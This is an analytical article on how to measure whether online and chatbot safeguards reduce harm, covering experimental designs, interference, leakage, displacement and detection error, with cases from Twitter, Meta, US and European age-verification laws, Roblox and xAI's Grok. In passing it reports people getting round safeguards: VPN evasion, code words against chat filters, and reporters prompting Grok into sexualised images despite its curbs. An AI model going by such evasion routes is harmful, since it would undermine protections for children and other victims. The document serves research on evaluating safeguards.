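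*Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) describes a Japanese platform for one-off jobs that changed its recommendations in one prefecture and used another as the comparison. The researchers rejected smaller areas because users near a border might see listings under both sets of rules. This made the comparison cleaner but left only two units, and they warn against drawing strong statistical conclusions from it. Even if they had chosen the prefecture for the change by coin toss, the smallest possible p-value would have been 0.5.

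Measuring a more common outcome greatly reduces the number of users needed. If a safeguard cuts conversations about self-harm by 20% from a rate of one per 1,000 person-months, each group needs about 350,000 person-months instead of 35 million, before allowing for differences between regions. The number of regions needed falls much less, from 27 per group to 22 with k at 0.25 and a million users per region, because a more common outcome doesn't make the regions more alike. The company also has to show that fewer such conversations mean fewer injuries, because teenagers might have learned to avoid the words that the classifier detects.

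A company can also switch the safeguard on and off in the same region at random times. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) notes that ride-hailing companies and online marketplaces often use this method, and Vaver and Koehler (2012), in *Periodic Measurement of Advertising Effectiveness Using Multiple-Test-Period Geo Experiments*, rotate regions between the test and comparison groups. Even one region can then provide useful evidence. For example, if the company randomly picks five of ten months for the safeguard to be on, there are 252 possible schedules. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) finds that switching is particularly useful when regions are very unequal in size, since each region serves as its own comparison.

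Switching a safeguard on and off works best when its effects begin and end quickly. A parent who learns of a crisis in March may still be watching closely in April, after the alerts have been turned off, and a teenager who has moved to another chatbot may not come back. Analysts call this carryover, and it makes the "off" months resemble the "on" months. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) offers a test that gives only a minimum for how long carryover lasts. It might show that effects last at least three weeks, but not that they are over by the fourth. Longer periods between switches give effects more time to fade but allow fewer switches. Repeatedly removing a crisis alert that families rely on could also be dangerous, so this method suits a small change to a break reminder better than a suicide safeguard.

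Companies could also pool their results. If three companies each randomly chose one of ten regions for launch, and each launch region then had the best result of its ten, the probability of this happening by luck would be one in a thousand. No company alone could get below one in ten. The companies would need to choose their regions independently, define harm the same way and agree to publish disappointing results as well as good ones. The pooled figure would describe a type of safeguard, such as crisis alerts in general, so a company with a poor version could benefit from its competitors' success.

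## Experiments that randomise users within a platform

A company with few regions can randomise the users inside one of them. Suppose OpenAI switched on a crisis notice for a random half of Canada's teenage accounts. Both halves would have the same laws, mix of languages and school holidays, and a new Canadian law or a frightening news story would affect them equally. The half without the notice would provide the counterfactual, so the company would not need to assume parallel trends or build a synthetic Canada from other countries.

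Randomising users also gives much more precise results than randomising regions. Suppose 10% of users get a harmful answer each month and a safeguard cuts this to 8%. With about 3,200 users in each group, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting the cut. If it randomised regions, it could need more than 20 in each group, however many users each region had. Very rare harms would still be hard to detect, because the 35 million person-months per group calculated earlier already assumed randomised individuals.

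### Twitter's prompt to reconsider a reply

In early 2021, Twitter ran an A/B test of a safeguard, a prompt that appeared when someone tried to send an English reply that a classifier rated as offensive (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021, *Reconsidering Tweets*). The prompt showed the reply again and let the user edit it, delete it or send it anyway.

Users entered the trial when they first wrote an offensive reply, and Twitter randomly assigned them either to see prompts or never to see them. The six-week trial included 219,052 users. All of them had written a reply that could trigger a prompt, so people who never write offensive replies did not dilute the result.

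Users in the prompt group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies, 6.4% fewer than the 6.20 in the other group (plausible range about 4% to 9%). The total number of replies did not change measurably, so the prompt does not seem to have made people leave conversations.

Users sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, edited 22% and cancelled 9%. Of 100 edited replies sampled, 37 had become less offensive, but in 18 the writer had only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks. Disguises could distort the result, because the classifier that triggered the prompts also counted the offensive replies. But disguised replies make up only about 4% of prompted replies, so they could explain at most a fifth of the measured fall.

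Roughly 30% of the fall came from users in the prompt group later writing fewer replies that qualified for a prompt, 1.94 each against 2.06 in the control group. But people cancelled 11% of replies at their first prompt and a smaller share at each later one, so six weeks of data may overstate the prompt's effect over a year. Twitter funded the study and employed all three researchers, though they did report a failed prediction, that prompted users would delete fewer tweets after posting them.

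### Facebook and Instagram feeds in the 2020 election

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, tested showing users the newest posts first, which some people had suggested as a remedy for political polarisation. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, around the American presidential election, a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users saw this chronological feed instead of the one ordered by the platform's algorithm. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

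The new feed greatly changed what people saw. University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that content from untrustworthy sources, on average 2.6% of Facebook feeds, rose by 69%, while uncivil posts, about 3.2% of feeds, fell by 43%. The published figures imply that people spent about a fifth less time on the platforms. But polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly over the three months. Whether a company judged the new feed a success would have depended on whether it measured uncivil posts or untrustworthy content.

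The trial could have missed a very small effect on attitudes. *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* notes that the standard errors for survey outcomes were at least 0.01 standard deviations, so the researchers would probably have missed effects below about 0.03. That is roughly a third of the estimated effect of Facebook's arrival on college students' mental health.

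A companion trial removed reshared posts from people's feeds, similar to a very strict version of WhatsApp's forwarding limit. Untrustworthy content fell by 31%, but political news fell by more than half, and participants ended up knowing less about the news. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that only 1.3% of users who saw the invitation took part. When the researchers weighted these volunteers to resemble all Facebook users, the loss of knowledge was no longer statistically significant.

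In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's algorithm during Guess and colleagues' experiment, to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election. The algorithmic feed used as the comparison therefore had unusually little untrustworthy content for part of the trial. Using a separate dataset, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24%. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the newest-first one, which is equivalent to the 69% rise from the algorithmic feed to the newest-first one.

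These figures allow a rough correction to the published gap. If the emergency changes took effect on election day, 3 November, they covered a little over half of the experiment and lowered the algorithmic feed's average by about 13%. Without them, the gap would have been about 32% instead of 41%, assuming they did not affect the newest-first feed. Facebook's usual algorithm therefore probably showed people less untrustworthy content than a newest-first feed, but by less than the published 41%. The correction is uncertain because the 24% is a before-and-after estimate. Bagchi and colleagues add that a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of the drop.

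The original paper acknowledged that results might have differed if the researchers had compared the status quo with another ranking system. That caveat is about the feed they introduced, whereas the criticism is about the status quo, which changed during the trial. The difference between the groups was still real, because users were assigned at random and both groups were studied over the same weeks. But it describes the effect of Facebook's algorithm during an emergency, and readers had taken it as a finding about the algorithm in general.

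A safeguard trial could go wrong in the same way if the company retrained its model or added a second safeguard halfway through. Guess and colleagues registered their plan in advance, but platforms do not register changes to their products. The public still does not know exactly when most of the 63 changes began or what each one did. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company that knows researchers are studying it could change its algorithm to look better. The emergency changes were also safeguards, and if Meta had withheld them from a random 1% of users and published the results, outsiders would have a much better estimate of their effect than a before-and-after drop provides.

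### Few public trials of chatbot safeguards

Few randomised trials of chatbot safeguards are public, and OpenAI has given no figures from its trials of Study Mode.

One of the closest examples is an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey, described in Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the American business school. One group practised with a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, another with a version whose safeguards made it give hints instead of answers, and a third with neither. After the researchers took the chatbots away, students who had used the ordinary version got grades 17% lower than those who had never had a chatbot. The safeguards prevented most of this harm. The experiment is unusually informative because it measured the harm to students' later grades rather than how often the chatbot withheld an answer.

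Other trials randomised something close to a safeguard. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those given a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. The harm described in the title is a reason to make models less sycophantic, although participants completed set sessions rather than using a chatbot as they pleased. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a study by OpenAI and MIT, compared voice with text, and personal conversations with impersonal ones.

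*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which a browser extension blocked 36 AI services for a random group of ChatGPT users, in two waves with 105 and 520 participants. Because the experiment took chatbots away altogether, its findings don't show what a safeguard would do for people who keep using a chatbot, or what years of use have done to them. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, explain why withdrawal is not the reverse of exposure. For example, people who stopped using a language app for a week would stay fluent even if the app had taught them the language.

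Researchers have also studied safeguards without randomising them. Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, tested a browser extension that flags flattery, overconfidence and other problems in chatbot replies. It recorded problems silently for one week, then showed its warnings to the 45 users in the second. Nearly all reported greater awareness of AI's risks, but the researchers say they cannot attribute the changes solely to the tool. Hiding the warnings from a random half of users in the second week would have separated the tool's effect from other causes, though 45 people are too few to detect a modest effect.

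*SAFE-Teen* (2026) examined 32,555 conversations between simulated teenagers and 18 chatbots. When the simulated teenager pushed back, most of the chatbots failed 10 to 12 percentage points more often on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse. Simulation is good for finding weaknesses in the chatbots' replies, but it can't show whether anyone comes to harm.

Trials are scarce partly because an experiment on a live product usually needs the company's cooperation, which is rare, as Tucker and Allen observe in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reordered the posts that 1,256 users of X saw for ten days, without the company's cooperation. Outside researchers could similarly use a browser extension to add a safeguard to ChatGPT for a random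 group of users, though it would miss conversations in the phone app.

### When one user's safeguard protects others

A face scan that keeps a scammer off a dating app protects everyone the scammer would have messaged, whether or not they have been scanned. This is an example of interference, where one person's outcome depends on whether other people have the safeguard. Katsaros and colleagues found signs of it on Twitter, in replies by people outside the trial to tweets that had qualified for a prompt. Of these replies, 2.9% were offensive when the tweet's writer was in the prompt group and 3.1% when the writer was not.

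Interference can make a user-level trial badly understate a safeguard's effect. Suppose users of a platform send an average of 12 abusive messages a year, and a prompt makes each user who gets it send 2 fewer. People also retaliate less when others are politer, which would prevent another 6 messages per user if everyone had the prompt. If half of users have it, everyone sends 3 fewer in retaliation. Users with the prompt then send 7 messages (12 − 2 − 3) and the others send 9, so the trial measures an effect of 2. Giving everyone the prompt would cut the average from 12 to 4, an effect of 8. The trial misses three-quarters of that effect because retaliation falls equally in both groups.

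The error can also go the other way. If scammers blocked by a filter turn to users without it, the comparison group suffers more scams than it otherwise would, and the filter looks better than it is.

A partly covered network may also behave differently from a fully covered one. Bak-Coleman and colleagues use the example of a power grid. If demand surges at a few substations, the rest of the grid compensates and nothing fails. If it surges at many, the whole grid fails, including substations that had no surge. In either case, an experimenter would find little difference between substations with and without surges, and might conclude that surges don't cause blackouts. Safeguards could have similar thresholds. Scamming on a dating app might remain profitable if the app scans the faces of a tenth of new users, but become unprofitable if it scans them all.

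The same problem limits what the election experiments can show. The lack of a change in attitudes is good evidence that switching one person's feed for three months does little to that person's politics. It does not prove that switching the whole country's feeds would do nothing, because a person with a newest-first feed still saw posts that friends had found through the algorithm and shared. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that such trials give steadier results for what people see than for what they come to believe.

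Interference is probably weaker for chatbots because most conversations are private. But a teenager whose request is blocked on their own account can borrow a classmate's phone or learn from the classmate how to get around the filter.

### Randomising the share of users covered

An experimenter can measure interference by randomising twice. In a randomised saturation design, as *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) defines it, the first draw sets the share of users in each region who will get the safeguard, and the second picks the users. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) gives an example with coverage of one-third in half of the groups and two-thirds in the rest. If a company also leaves some regions uncovered and covers others completely, the platform in the example would produce these averages of abusive messages per user:

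| Share covered | Covered users | Uncovered users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12 | 12 |
| One-third | 8 | 10 | 9.3 |
| Two-thirds | 6 | 8 | 6.7 |
| Everyone | 4 | – | 4 |

Halloran (2024), in *Designs for Vaccine Studies*, sets out four effects that such a design can recover. For regions with two-thirds coverage, they are:

| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Covered and uncovered users in the same regions | 6 − 8 = −2 |
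| Indirect | Uncovered users there and users in regions without the safeguard | 8 − 12 = −4 |
| Total | Covered users there and users in regions without the safeguard | 6 − 12 = −6 |
| Overall | All users there and users in regions without the safeguard | 6.7 − 12 = −5.3 |

The total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. An ordinary user-level trial finds only the direct effect. Comparing fully covered regions with uncovered ones gives −8, the effect of launching to everyone. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (2026) sets out the conditions for this interpretation, including that users affect one another only within their own region. A company that tried only one-third and two-thirds coverage could get the right answer here by drawing a straight line through the two averages. This works only because the invented effects happen to follow a straight line,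 which the effects in the power grid case do not.

A few regions with many users may be enough to estimate the direct effect precisely, because it comes from comparing users within regions, but the indirect effect comes from comparing regions and so again requires dozens of them. According to *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020), researchers cannot calculate a valid margin of error without a further assumption. They commonly assume that the effect on a user depends on how many others have the safeguard, not which ones. That may be wrong for bullying, where a prompt shown to one ringleader could reduce bullying more than prompts shown to twenty bystanders.

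These ideas come largely from vaccine research, but Halloran knows of no vaccine trial that randomised at both stages. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* describes a health programme trial in Honduras that did, first randomising villages to different levels of coverage and then randomising households within them.

Researchers can sometimes get similar information from a simpler trial. A cholera vaccine trial in Matlab, Bangladesh, randomised individuals, but the share of people vaccinated mostly ranged from 20% to 80% across neighbourhoods. Halloran reports that the estimated direct effect generally shrank as coverage rose, and that the vaccine seemed to have no significant direct effect in the neighbourhoods with the most coverage. The likely reason is that vaccinated neighbours already protected unvaccinated people there. A platform could likewise check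 whether users without the safeguard fare better when more of their contacts happen to have it.

### When a company cannot withhold a safeguard

Sometimes a company cannot give a safeguard to some users and not to others. A law may require age checks for everyone, or a safer model may replace the old one for all users at once. Managers may also refuse to withhold a crisis alert from randomly chosen teenagers.

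If a safeguard is optional, the company can randomise encouragement. Every parent could link an account to their teenager's and receive alerts, but only a random half would get an invitation explaining how. Suppose 15% of invited parents link their accounts, compared with 5% of the others, and harmful episodes occur at rates of 11.8 and 12.0 per thousand teenagers. The effect among families that link because of the invitation is

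(difference in harm) / (difference in take-up) = (11.8 − 12.0) / (0.15 − 0.05) = −2 per thousand.

Economists call this a local average treatment effect. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* also reports one, because people assigned to give up chatbots may not do so.

The calculation assumes that the invitation reduces harm only by getting parents to link accounts. That assumption would fail if, for example, the invitation prompted a parent to talk with their child without linking accounts, and the talk reduced harm. The calculation also assumes that the invitation doesn't discourage any parents from linking. The result applies only to families that an invitation can persuade to link accounts, and their teenagers may not be the ones most at risk.

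Encouragement also needs far more users than randomising the alerts themselves. Detecting the fall from 12.0 to 11.8 per thousand would take about 4.6 million teenagers per group. If the company could randomise the alerts among families willing to use them, and the effect were the same 2 per thousand, about 43,000 per group would be enough. If a more persuasive invitation doubled the difference in take-up, the encouragement experiment would need only about a quarter as many teenagers.

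A short delay is another option. During the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, researchers randomised groups of patients' contacts to vaccination immediately or 21 days later. Halloran reports that, from ten days after randomisation, there were no cases among people vaccinated immediately and 16 in the delayed groups. Three weeks was long enough because Ebola spreads quickly among contacts. A three-week delay would reveal much less about a safeguard against self-harm, because self-harm is rarer and its rate may take months to change.

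A company can test a compulsory safeguard by comparing users just either side of the cutoff that decides who gets it. ChatGPT for Teens stops at 18, for example, and users just below that age should be very similar in other ways to users just above it. Turning 18 also changes people's legal rights and often coincides with leaving school, which could affect the comparison. If OpenAI's age-prediction software gives each account a score and moves it to the teen version above a certain value, comparing accounts just either side of that value may be a better test. Either result would apply only to people near the cutoff and would reveal little about 13-year-olds.

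## Leakage across borders and displacement of harm

Comparing a region that has a safeguard with one still waiting for it assumes that the safeguard reaches only people in the first region and that harm doesn't move between regions. But online, some people in the first region get around the safeguard, some in the second have it anyway, and harm can move to another region or service. The first two problems usually make the safeguard look weaker than it is, while displaced harm usually makes it look stronger.

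### Imperfect coverage

Suppose a safeguard would cut harm by 40% if it covered everyone. A company launches it in one of two similar regions, each with 100 incidents a month. It reaches only 70% of users in the launched region because the rest evade it. It also reaches 10% of users in the waiting region, perhaps because they connect through an employer's network abroad. Incidents then fall by 28 in the launched region and by 4 in the waiting one, so difference-in-differences gives a reduction of 24%. In general, the comparison shows

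e × (c₁ − c₀),

where e is the reduction with full coverage, c₁ is the share of users covered in the launched region and c₀ is the share covered in the waiting region. Here that is 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.1).

The launch cut harm in the launched region by 28%, so the comparison's estimate of 24% is slightly too low even for the effect of the leaky safeguard. An analyst who knows both coverage rates can divide 24% by the difference between them, 0.6, and recover the 40%, much as dividing by the difference in take-up gives the effect in an encouragement experiment. But this works only if the people who escape are at average risk, and people who deliberately evade a safeguard may be at higher risk than others. If the 30% who escape account for half of all incidents, the safeguard prevents 20 incidents in the launched region instead of 28.

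When a safeguard covers both regions equally, the comparison shows no effect, however well the safeguard works. This can happen without evasion, for example if a company quietly extends a feature to the waiting regions while researchers are still using them for comparison.

### Harm that moves

Now suppose coverage is perfect, and incidents in the launched region fall from 100 to 60. Ten of the 40 missing incidents have moved to an equally large waiting region, perhaps because scammers now target victims there, and incidents in that region rise from 100 to 110. The gap between the regions is 50, but total incidents have fallen by only 30, from 200 to 170.

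If P is the number of incidents prevented and M is the number that move to the waiting region, the launched region loses P + M and the waiting region gains M. The gap is therefore

P + 2M,

which counts each moved incident twice. A safeguard that prevents nothing can look excellent by this measure. If it merely pushes 20 incidents across the border, the regions end at 80 and 120, and the gap is 40.

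Comparing the launched region with more waiting regions removes only part of the error. If the ten moved incidents spread evenly over ten waiting regions, each gains one and the gap shrinks to 41. The analyst still counts the moved incidents as prevented, because they have disappeared from the launched region and are spread too thinly to notice elsewhere. The same error occurs when harm moves to a rival service that the study doesn't cover. The gap is then 40, and the company's own data doesn't show that ten of those incidents happened on another app.

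### Age checks in American states

The best measurements of leakage and displacement come from US state laws on pornography sites. In January 2023, Louisiana began requiring sites with substantial adult content to verify that visitors are at least 18, and more than 20 other states have since passed similar laws. Pornhub, the largest site, blocked all visitors in most of these states, including adults. Its two biggest competitors kept operating without age checks.

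Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, studied age-verification laws using Google Trends, which tracks how popular a search term is in each state. They registered their plan in advance and used synthetic control, with states that had no such law as the comparison. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main compliant site were down 51%, searches for the main non-compliant site were up 48.1%, and searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a device appear to be in another place, were up 23.6%. The 2025 preprint, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, gave the same percentages but put the number of states with such laws at 17 besides Louisiana, compared with more than 20 in the published version.

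The 51% fall and the 48.1% rise are percentages of different starting numbers, so they don't show that demand simply moved from one site to the other. If people had searched for the compliant site 100 times a week and the other site 60 times, there would have been 51 fewer searches for the first and 29 more for the second, a clear net fall. If they had searched for the other site 110 times, the total would have risen slightly. Lang and colleagues conclude that the laws probably reduced consumption overall, but these percentages alone can't establish that.

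Searches are also only a rough measure of visits. Lang and colleagues found strong correlations between search interest and estimated website traffic from 2020 to 2025, but many people go straight to a site without searching. Others use a VPN, which can make a search from Texas look like one from a state without a law. That search is missing from the Texas data and may be added to the comparison group, so the analysis can count it twice even though only the person's apparent location has changed.

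Google Trends also doesn't report users' ages. The laws are meant to protect children, but the results would look the same whether the laws had stopped most children and few adults or most adults and few children.

Searches for VPNs are even harder to interpret. *Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws* (Ford, 2025), a paper from an American policy think tank, also used Google Trends and found that these searches rose by about 47% in the week that Pornhub blocked a state. The increase faded after about 20 weeks, but people may have kept using VPNs, since someone who has installed one has no reason to keep searching for it.

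Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided most of these problems with records from a panel of about 550,000 American internet users. Software on the panel members' devices logged which sites they visited and for how long. Each device also had a fixed home location, so a visit through a VPN still counted towards the state where the person lived. The researchers compared states where Pornhub had closed with states where it was still open, and worked out what happened to every 100 hours that people had previously spent on the 25 most popular adult sites:

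| What happened to the time | Hours |
|---|---|
| Already on sites that never restricted access | 50 |
| Stayed on restricted sites, apparently through VPNs | 30 |
| Moved from restricted to unrestricted sites | 10 |
| No longer spent on these sites | 10 |

Time on Pornhub fell by 54%, but time on all adult sites fell by only about 8%. A company that measured a safeguard only on its own service would report the larger drop.

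The panel also shows how searches can exaggerate displacement. Time spent on the unrestricted sites rose by about a fifth (ten extra hours on top of 50), and time on the two largest rose by at most 28%, even if they received all the extra hours. Searches for the largest site rose by 48.1%. The two studies cover different periods and states, but part of the difference is probably because newcomers search for a site by name, while regular visitors don't need to.

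The 30 hours are an inference, because the data do not directly record VPN use. Some of that time may have been spent on Pornhub's notice about the block, but such visits should have become rarer as people learned about it, and the measured effect stayed stable. The panel also misses private browsing, which doesn't get around a state block, so the omission probably affects how well the results represent other users more than it biases the comparison.

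The most serious limitation is that everyone in the panel is an adult. Brown and colleagues looked for indirect evidence about minors, and what they found conflicts. People aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more, which suggests that teenagers might also evade the laws easily. But viewing on desktop computers fell more in homes with children than in homes without, which suggests that the laws might have stopped some children. In most states, the study also measured the effect of a block on everyone, and an age check that lets adults through could lead to less evasion.

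### Age checks in Europe

A law or launch announcement doesn't guarantee that a safeguard is in place. For *X-rated Compliance Theater*, Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari (2026) visited 154 popular adult sites in June 2026 through connections in four countries that require age checks. They found checks on 69 sites when connecting from the United Kingdom, 38 from France, 7 from Germany and 4 from Italy. A researcher who classified countries by their laws would count Italy as a launched region, although fewer than 3% of the sites checked ages there.

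These shares count each site equally, though some sites have far more visitors than others. To estimate the share of visitors covered, a researcher would have to weight each site by its traffic in that country. Even then, the result would describe only visitors who didn't evade the check.

Evasion appears to be easy. When the researchers connected from places that do not require age checks, only two of the 154 sites still required proof of age, and both did so in all of the more than 20 jurisdictions tested. One other site seemed to detect and block commercial VPNs. Lavermicocca and colleagues also defeated many of the checks directly, so a determined user may not need to appear to be abroad. The test did not measure how many people evade the checks. The American panel gives some idea of this for adults, who apparently kept about 30 of their 50 hours on restricted sites.

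The two sites that check everyone are also examples of stray coverage, because their visitors in countries without a law are checked too. A study that used those countries for comparison would find no effect on these sites, even if the checks kept every child out.

Roblox has made a similar choice. Its age checks for chat began in three countries but have applied worldwide since January 2026. Roblox told Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, that because the launch was worldwide, "a user cannot use a VPN to switch territories and evade this check". That is true, but the company acknowledged that children can still get around the check by using someone else's account or sharing a device with a sibling or an adult. It tries to catch such cases by looking for behaviour that doesn't match the account's recorded age.

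A global launch therefore protects users better but makes the effect of the safeguard harder to measure. When Ofcom asked what the checks had achieved, Roblox said it was still assessing their overall impact. By then it had no regions without the checks left to compare with. Data from the few weeks when only three countries required the checks could still be useful, but that is a short time to detect a change in harm. Users in those countries could also have switched territory, so a comparison from that period may understate the effect of the worldwide version.

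### xAI's regional limits on Grok images

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, is available on X and through its own website and app. At the end of December 2025, it gained a feature that let users edit photos posted on X, and people used it to undress women and children in pictures. After an international outcry, the company announced new limits on 14 January 2026, including a regional one. According to the German broadcaster DW, the company said it would block all users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". The block applied to Grok's account on X and the version of Grok built into X. TechSpot reported that the United Kingdom was among the places covered.

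Several outsiders tested Grok soon afterwards, but their tests reveal more about gaps between xAI's products than about the regional block:

- **The Associated Press.** Kurtenbach (2026), in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, reported that on 15 January free users could still reach the editing tool on X, on Grok's website and in its app. An account based in California could still produce images of people in bikinis. It is unclear whether xAI counted California among the places where this was illegal, so the result could mean either that the block had failed or that it had never applied there.
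- **WIRED.** Using free accounts on Grok's website, reporters in both the United Kingdom and the United States removed clothing from pictures of men, according to WIRED's *Elon Musk's Grok 'Undressing' Problem Isn't Fixed*. This is the closest of these tests to a regional comparison, but the announced block did not cover the website.
- **AI Forensics.** This European research group sampled images posted by Grok's account on X. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half at the end of December to below 10% by 13–14 January.

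AI Forensics measured a large fall, but the regional block probably didn't cause it, because xAI announced the block only late on 14 January. A more likely cause is an earlier change, such as the decision around 9 January to restrict image generation to paying users. The group also found that Grok's website and app would produce far more explicit pictures than Grok on X, including full nudity. Some users may have moved there. Nobody outside the company can say how many, because images made on the website or in the app don't appear on X unless someone shares them.

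To test the regional block itself, someone would have had to send the same requests to the same version of Grok on X, on the same days, from places inside and outside the block, and there was little time to do so. In a Dutch court case, the companies said that strict limits on images of real people in revealing clothing had applied worldwide since at least 20 January, six days after the announcement. If so, no region was left without them for comparison, and later tests could show only whether the worldwide limits worked.

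Those tests found serious failures. *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (Reuters, 2026) describes tests by nine reporters. Grok's public account on X had largely stopped producing such pictures, but the chatbot still made them even when told that the person had not consented. On 9 March, Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, got Grok to make a video of a real man undressing. Amsterdam District Court (2026) ruled on 26 March that there was reasonable doubt about the safeguards, and threatened xAI with penalties of €100,000 a day. Ofcom opened an investigation of X in January and was still deciding in mid-October whether the platform had broken the law, according to *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026).

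The Dutch ruling also shows a basic weakness of regional limits on image abuse. A location block normally depends on where the user is, but the person harmed may live elsewhere. The judge banned Grok from undressing residents of the Netherlands without their consent, reasoning that the damage occurs there even if X spreads the pictures abroad. Offlimits (2026) argues that because Grok doesn't check where the people in pictures live, xAI can no longer offer the function anywhere.

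This mismatch would distort a comparison too. Suppose there are 100 abusive images of people in each of two countries, 80 from users at home and 20 from users in the other country. A perfect block on users in one country would cut images of its own residents from 100 to 20 and images of the other country's residents from 100 to 80. An analyst comparing the two countries would see a gap of 60, although the block had prevented 100 images, 80 of them of its own country's residents. Harm that crosses borders makes the safeguard look weaker here because the country without the block gets some of the benefit, while the country with the block is still harmed by users abroad.

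### Data that separate leakage from displacement

Leakage shrinks the estimated effect of a safeguard when it makes the two regions more alike, either because people in the launch region escape the safeguard or because people in the waiting region benefit from it. Displacement inflates the estimate when harm moves to the waiting region or out of the data. The two errors can occur together and partly cancel, so either could be large even when the result looks plausible.

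An analyst can't tell from the size of the gap which error is present. In the displacement example, incidents fell from 100 to 60 in the launched region and rose from 100 to 110 in the waiting one. If incidents were rising by 10 everywhere that month, none moved between regions. The launched region would have reached 110 without the safeguard, so the true effect is the full gap of 50. If incidents were otherwise steady, 10 moved to the waiting region and the safeguard prevented only 30.

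A third group of regions, unlikely to receive displaced harm, could help settle this. If incidents there also rise to 110, a general increase is the better explanation. If they stay at 100, displacement is more likely. If incidents in the waiting region instead fall to 96 while those in the third group stay at 100, some of the safeguard's benefit has probably leaked. For online harm, the third group should have a different language and few social ties to the other regions. Geographic distance matters less, since scammers who write in English can move from British victims to Australian ones more easily than to French ones.

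A company can measure leakage more directly by counting how many people in each region the safeguard actually covers. It should assign people to the region where they usually live, as the American panel did, not the one where their connection appears to be that day. Accounts that seem to move abroad in launch week are a warning sign of leakage. When one person harms another, as in scams and image abuse, the company also needs to record both people's regions.

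Displacement to other services is the hardest to detect from inside a company, because the company cannot see what people do after they leave. A panel that follows the same people across many services can show where they go, if it includes the age group the safeguard is meant to protect. Hospital records sorted by home address provide broader evidence, because they include injuries regardless of which chatbot the person had been using.

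## Measuring whether harm has fallen

Hospital records take months to arrive and rarely show which app or chatbot a patient was using. Companies therefore mostly judge a safeguard by counts from their own systems, such as how many people use it, how much it blocks and how many users report a problem. Each of these counts can move in the opposite direction to actual harm.

### Take-up, blocks, reports and harm

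Suppose adults on a gaming platform make 1,000 attempts a month to contact children they don't know. A filter blocks 600, and 400 get through. The next month, the filter blocks only 300. If some adults have given up and attempts have fallen to 500, 200 get through. If the adults have instead learned to get around the filter and still make 1,000 attempts, 700 get through. The number of blocked attempts is the same in both cases, although unwanted contact has halved in the first and risen by 75% in the second.

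The company could use reports to tell the two cases apart if children kept reporting one contact in ten, because it would receive either 20 reports or 70. But the share that children report can change too. If the platform adds a simpler reporting button and children start to report one contact in five, 200 contacts produce 40 reports, as many as before the improvement.

Take-up is an even less direct measure of harm, because it counts the people a safeguard could protect, whether or not anyone was going to hurt them. Even the number of contacts that get through is an imperfect measure, because a child may ignore hundreds of brief messages but be harmed by one long exchange that moves to another app, where the platform can't see it.

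### Counts that depend on detection

When software or human reviewers count harmful conversations, the result depends on two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that they flag, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless ones that they flag by mistake. The rate a company measures is then

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate).

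If 10 in every 1,000 conversations are harmful and the detector finds 40% of them with no false positives, the measured rate is 4 per 1,000. The company then launches a safeguard that halves the true rate to 5, and at the same time improves its detector so that it finds 80%. The measured rate is still 4, so the safeguard appears to have had no effect. Comparing against waiting regions doesn't solve the problem if those regions keep the old detector until they get the safeguard. Their measured rate also stays at 4, so difference-in-differences gives an effect of zero.

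Detection can also get worse. Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, studied players whose messages the platform's filter had masked. Many then split a message over several lines, used code words or changed spellings, and some sent test messages to see what the filter would allow. If such tricks cut a detector's sensitivity from 40% to 20%, the measured rate falls from 4 to 2 while the true rate stays at 10.

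False positives matter most when harm is rare. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the 990 harmless conversations in every 1,000 produce about 10 false alarms, so the measured rate is 13.9 per 1,000 instead of 4. If harm halves and the detector stays the same, the measured rate falls only to about 12, a drop of 14% when the true drop was 50%.

An analyst who knows both error rates can work backwards:

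true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

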